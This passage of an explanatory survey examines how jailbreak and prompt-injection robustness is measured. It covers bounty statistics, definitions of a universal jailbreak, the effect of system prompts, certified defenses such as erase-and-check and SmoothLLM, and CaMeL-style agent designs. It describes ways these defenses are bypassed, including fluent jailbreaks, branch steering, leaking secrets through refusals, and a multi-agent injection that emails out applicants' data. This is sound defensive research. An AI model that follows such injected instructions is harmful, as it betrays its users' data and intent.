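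The total number of hours also doesn't show who spent them or how. If all 405 people invited to the first bounty had taken part, they would have averaged less than 12 hours each, but a few people may have done most of the work. Skill and tools can matter more than time. Paid participants made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak, but expert red teamers outside the bounty program found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute later reported an automated attack that succeeded against classifiers of this kind.

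Some claims report only how much testing was done. Reflection says two outside firms spent 1,500 hours red-teaming several versions of its model across 13 kinds of harm, or about 115 hours per kind if spread evenly, but it doesn't say how many attacks succeeded. The company used failures from earlier rounds in training, so the work may have improved the model, but the hours alone are not evidence that the model resisted any attacks.

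### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

People often call a jailbreak "narrow" if it works on only a few requests and "universal" if it works on many, but the boundary varies between studies.

| Study | What counts as universal |
|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, definition | Detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in one domain |
| Sharma and colleagues, one test | Answers to all ten questions, with at least half the usual detail |
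| Cunningham and colleagues, definition | Success on a majority of questions in one domain |
| Cunningham and colleagues, test | Answers to all eight questions, with at least half the usual detail |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Nearly identical attacks that succeed on at least three tasks |

Suppose an attack gets detailed answers to seven of the eight questions. It satisfies both written definitions, since seven out of eight is 88%, but it fails the test for a universal jailbreak because it missed one question. A company could accurately report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even though a critic could accurately call this attack universal. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by also counting high-risk attacks. Even an attack that worked on three of the eight questions might count as universal by the standard of Dziemian and colleagues.

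Whether an attack is universal also depends on the domain. An attack that gets a model to answer every question about one kind of weapon is universal within that subject but narrow if the domain is all harmful requests. To settle a dispute over the word "universal", the two sides would need to state the list of requests, the share that must succeed, how detailed the answers must be and whether the attacker may adjust the prompt for each request.

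Automated graders in both of Anthropic's studies compared answers with a list of expected points, but a detailed answer can still be inaccurate. Some attacks also make the model less capable, so an attacker might get a long answer to every question and still not have instructions that work. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the types that got past the older design. The attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

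### Uneven effort, incentives and private data

A public challenge can draw many attackers who each make little effort. Willison (2026) describes one in which about 2,000 people tried to make an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret by sending it email. None of the 6,000 attempts worked. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05% per attempt, a tenth of the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena. But these attackers averaged three attempts each, while Arena participants averaged 585. The assistant also had explicit rules against following instructions in email, and the challenge had only one target. The result is encouraging about casual attackers but is much weaker evidence about persistent ones.

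Effort was also uneven within the Arena, because people could switch freely between models and tasks, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Still, most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's ASR and its number of attackers. Uneven attention is therefore less likely to explain the large differences between models, but it could still have affected the order of models with similar scores.

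Rewards bring in people a research team would not find on its own, but they also affect what those people report. Someone who discovers a universal jailbreak may keep it secret if it is worth more to them than the bounty. The organizers have interests too. Gray Swan sells security products, Anthropic proposed the Arena competition, and employees of several companies whose models were tested co-wrote the paper. The hidden model names and automated checks made favoritism harder, and the two government institutes received the full data.

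Outside researchers can't check most of the data. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on open models, and the public received the 95 attacks on Qwen. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for 78 model releases, also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Secrecy also stops effective attacks from spreading, but it prevents other teams from finding duplicated attacks or judging errors. A company that trains on its share of the data may later do well on related attacks without becoming more robust to new ones.

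### The same model with a different system prompt

A red team tests a model as it is set up at the time, but operators give the same model many different system prompts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences affect resistance to jailbreaks in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier instructions and conversation put a model in. They tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters in a default state and with five system prompts unrelated to safety, each of which gave the model a personality trait, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness.

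They used three attack methods to prepare jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests on the model in its default state, then sent the same text to the model in all six states. They removed randomness from the models' answers. The table gives the ASRs for one of the methods, LAA, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible words.

| Model | Default | Lowest with a personality prompt | Highest with a personality prompt | Stability score |
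|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10% | 58% | 0.600 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6% | 38% | 0.802 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72% | 84% | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 86% | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 90% | 96% | 0.956 |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92% | 100% | 0.950 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 0.977 |

On Llama 2 7B, the prompt for conscientiousness raised the number of successful attacks from 1 in 50 to 29 in 50. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every request in every state, so the prompts alone didn't stop them from refusing. With AutoDAN, another attack method, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B instead fell from 54% in the default state to 2% in one of the other states.

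Park and colleagues emphasize that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality prompt made the model more vulnerable than the default. We would expect about the same count if the default were a typical state. It would be the most vulnerable of the six states only about one time in six, so some other state would be more vulnerable in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the changes is better evidence that a single test can mislead.

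They also tried 15 prompts that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a teacher or translator. On Llama 2 13B, the default ASR was 14%, and these prompts changed it by between −10 and +50 points. The original prompt for agreeableness gave an ASR of 6%, but ten paraphrases averaged 18.4%, so the same trait could make the model look safer or less safe than the default, depending on the wording.

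The stability score in the table is 1 − 2 × (the standard deviation of the ASR over the six states). For Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, so the score is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe. Vicuna scores best because the attack almost always works on it.

The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and LAA succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them, whichever prompt they had. Park and colleagues also replayed fixed jailbreaks without adapting them to each state, so a 2% result may mean only that the attack no longer fitted the model's new instructions. Larger models may be either more stable or less stable. An operator can find out by having attackers test the system with its real system prompt, and by repeating the test when that prompt changes.

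## Mathematical guarantees and security by system design

However strong the attacker, the tests described so far can't rule out that some other attack would succeed. A mathematical guarantee covers every attack in a stated set, including ones nobody has tried. Its value depends on how closely that set matches what real attackers do, and on whether the proof's assumptions hold in the running system.

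### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, an early defense of this kind for language models. It targets attacks such as GCG that add text to a harmful request. The defense uses a safety filter, which can be any classifier that labels text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion, until it has deleted d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the defense blocks the prompt.

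Suppose a visitor asks the cinema's chatbot for a film's ending in 12 tokens and adds 5 tokens of gibberish at the end. Erase-and-check examines versions with 17, 16, 15, 14, 13 and 12 tokens, and the last is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the defense always blocks the attack, whatever the 5 added tokens are. With d set to 20, the same holds for any suffix of up to 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, far too many to test.

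In symbols, let h(P) be 1 if the filter flags prompt P and 0 if it doesn't, and let EC(P) be the same for erase-and-check. For harmful prompts P drawn from any collection, the theorem is

average of EC(P + α) ≥ average of h(P), for every added text α of at most d tokens.

The defense therefore detects attacked requests at least as often as the filter detects plain ones. This let the researchers calculate a "certified accuracy" without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92% on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 of those requests.

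The theorem is sound, but it doesn't make either percentage apply to other requests. The 100% comes from an ordinary test of DistilBERT on 120 AdvBench requests, after the researchers trained and validated it on the remaining 400. Because AdvBench is so repetitive, many of the test requests were probably very similar to requests in that data.

Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlapped, and the defense passed at least 97% of harmless prompts with either filter. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK suggest that real users' prompts could cause more false alarms.

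Kumar and colleagues extended the guarantee to a block of text inserted anywhere in the request, and to single tokens scattered through it, but the number of checks rises steeply. For a 30-token prompt, a guarantee against six tokens at the end takes 7 checks, while one against six scattered tokens takes 768,212. Even with the small classifier, the scattered version took 28 seconds per prompt in their tests.

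### Attacks outside the stated set

The theorem applies only if the original request is still in the prompt, word for word, with no more than d tokens added. It doesn't cover a request that the attacker has wrapped in a long bedtime story, translated, put into cipher or spread over several messages. The filter may still catch some of these attacks, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Later tests fit this description. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared three defenses using attacks prepared against undefended models, and erase-and-check appeared the most solid. One attack, which combines a prompt template with an optimized string, still had a non-trivial success rate on every model. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested defenses on six open models with 100 jailbreaks from public sources, focusing on fluent attacks such as role-play, where the harmful meaning runs through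 the whole text. The attack success rate was exactly the same however many tokens erase-and-check deleted, as expected when there is no added string to remove. These results don't contradict the theorem, but it gives operators no protection against such attacks.

### Guarantees that depend on a measurement

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, presented at about the same time, relies on the fragility of the strings that GCG finds. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. If α is the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the defense succeeds with probability

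Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time. With an α of 0.3, it succeeds only 15% of the time, which is worse than using one altered copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so the guarantee depends on α. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a jailbreak always fails once k or more characters of the added string have changed.

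Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. Attack success declined gradually as more characters changed. On one curve they fitted to Llama 2 results, about 10% of attacks still worked after 10 changes, and the rate leveled off at about 4%. They propose a weaker guarantee, in which the attack may survive with a small probability ε. This is more realistic, but ε has to be estimated from known attacks, so the guarantee extends only to new attacks that are at least as fragile as those, and fluent jailbreaks often aren't. Pratap and colleagues report a case in which changing characters raised the attack success rate.

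An abstract can make such a guarantee sound much broader than it is. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) present a version of SmoothLLM that repairs each altered copy before the model reads it. The abstract calls this "a guaranteed defense method", and adds that it can defend against attacks with odd strings and attacks in ordinary language, in both established and adaptive settings. The theorem is about voting. To succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, the defense needs

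α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

If the model refuses a single altered copy at least 89% of the time (α ≥ 0.89), a vote among ten copies raises that rate to at least 95%. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular attack meets this condition. The paper supports its claims about kinds of attack with experiments, which have the same limits as any other test. A reader of the abstract could easily, but wrongly, conclude that Lin and colleagues had proved the defense secure against adaptive attackers.

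### How CaMeL keeps untrusted data from changing the plan

All these defenses need a model or classifier to recognize something harmful. Dziemian and colleagues call for protection at the level of the whole system. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nasr and colleagues did not attack systems of this kind.

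*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design in detail. Suppose the cinema's manager tells an agent to find the projectionist's address in the staff notes and email her tonight's schedule.

1. A "privileged" model reads the manager's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the notes, extract the address, send the schedule to it.
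2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the address as a value that the privileged model never sees.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Values computed from tagged data inherit the tags. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the action.

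If an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the agent to refund every ticket, nothing happens, because the program has no refund step and the notes can't add one. This holds for any wording of the injection. But the attacker could still get the quarantined model to return a false address, and the program would send the schedule there. The tags are meant to stop this. A policy might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, and an address from the notes would fail that check.

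The policy checks where data came from, which doesn't distinguish a genuine entry from a forged one. The true address comes from the same notes, so the manager's legitimate request would also fail.

### What the protection costs

The loss of usefulness has two parts, which researchers have measured separately. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of fixing the plan in advance, with no permission policies set. It used 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work to four others. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result turns out to be incomplete.

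Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much the permission checks further reduce performance. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, and also ran the tasks with AgentDojo's injections. The totals in the last column differ because some attacked runs did not finish. Even with the checks off, the two models were still separate and the plan was still fixed.

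| Model | Permission checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The checks cut the number of completed tasks almost in half and prevented only a handful of successful attacks. But AgentDojo can't measure their main benefit, which is protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. Its injections are fixed, and in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the program would never contain.

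Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with the checks on, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, but they didn't run an undefended agent for comparison. Of the other 48 tasks, the policies blocked at least 17. In at least 22, the program didn't do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix.

### Attacks that CaMeL does not stop

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If a user tells the agent to pay a bill based on a document, and an attacker has replaced the document, the agent follows the user's request when it pays the attacker. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case, according to Garby and colleagues. An injection can also make the quarantined model return false information, so a summary of a document may be wrong even if the agent takes no forbidden action.

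In branch steering, the attacker chooses among steps that the program already contains. Suppose the cinema's program refunds a ticket if an email reports a broken projector and otherwise only replies. An attacker can then get a refund by sending a false report. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their programs need many branches to cover what might appear on the screen, and the paper reports that some branch steering attacks still work even with additional defenses. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of their original performance.

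Other gaps are in the implementation. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of a secret when a program changes a public variable only under a secret condition. If the change doesn't happen, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. CaMeL also reruns failed programs from outside the part that tracks data, so each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest. CaMeL has no formal proof, which would have ruled out such leaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python such as dynamic typing make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

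### Guarantees that fail when systems are combined

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for several agents together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injection. The first two agents correctly treated it as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the third. The third agent treats its instructions as trusted, so it followed the injection and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent's own guarantee held.

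Their repair gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the repair. All the attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to another as instructions.

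The 0.2% would have looked reassuring in an ordinary test, but an attacker who knew about the gap could exploit it. Even without protection, GPT-5.5 had an attack success rate of 0.0%, as did GPT-5 Mini against AgentDojo's fixed attack. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lost 3.2 percentage points more than separate CaMeL agents did. The repair uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it also has the same flaw in tracking public variables.

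### Buying back usefulness

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks a program against written rules before it runs, such as a rule that an agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer. If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model can try to repair it. Checking in advance avoids wasted work and covers rules about the order of actions, which CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT fully covers 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool-use policies, and CaMeL still handles those that depend on information available only at run time.

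Garby and colleagues instead built a new programming language, LLMbda, and proved its central security property in Lean, where a computer checks every step of a proof. The property is roughly that secret data can't affect what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. The same theorem can also show that untrusted data doesn't affect trusted results. It covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Developers must still label their data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools.

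Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Part of the gain comes from "endorsement", which lets the privileged model mark specific untrusted data in advance as allowed to pass a check. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 on one model and from 31 to 26 on another.

Endorsing data also removes it from the guarantee against injections, though the guarantee for secrets remains. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent had endorsed them. Turning endorsement off blocked this attack, but it also prevented the agent from doing the task for an honest user.
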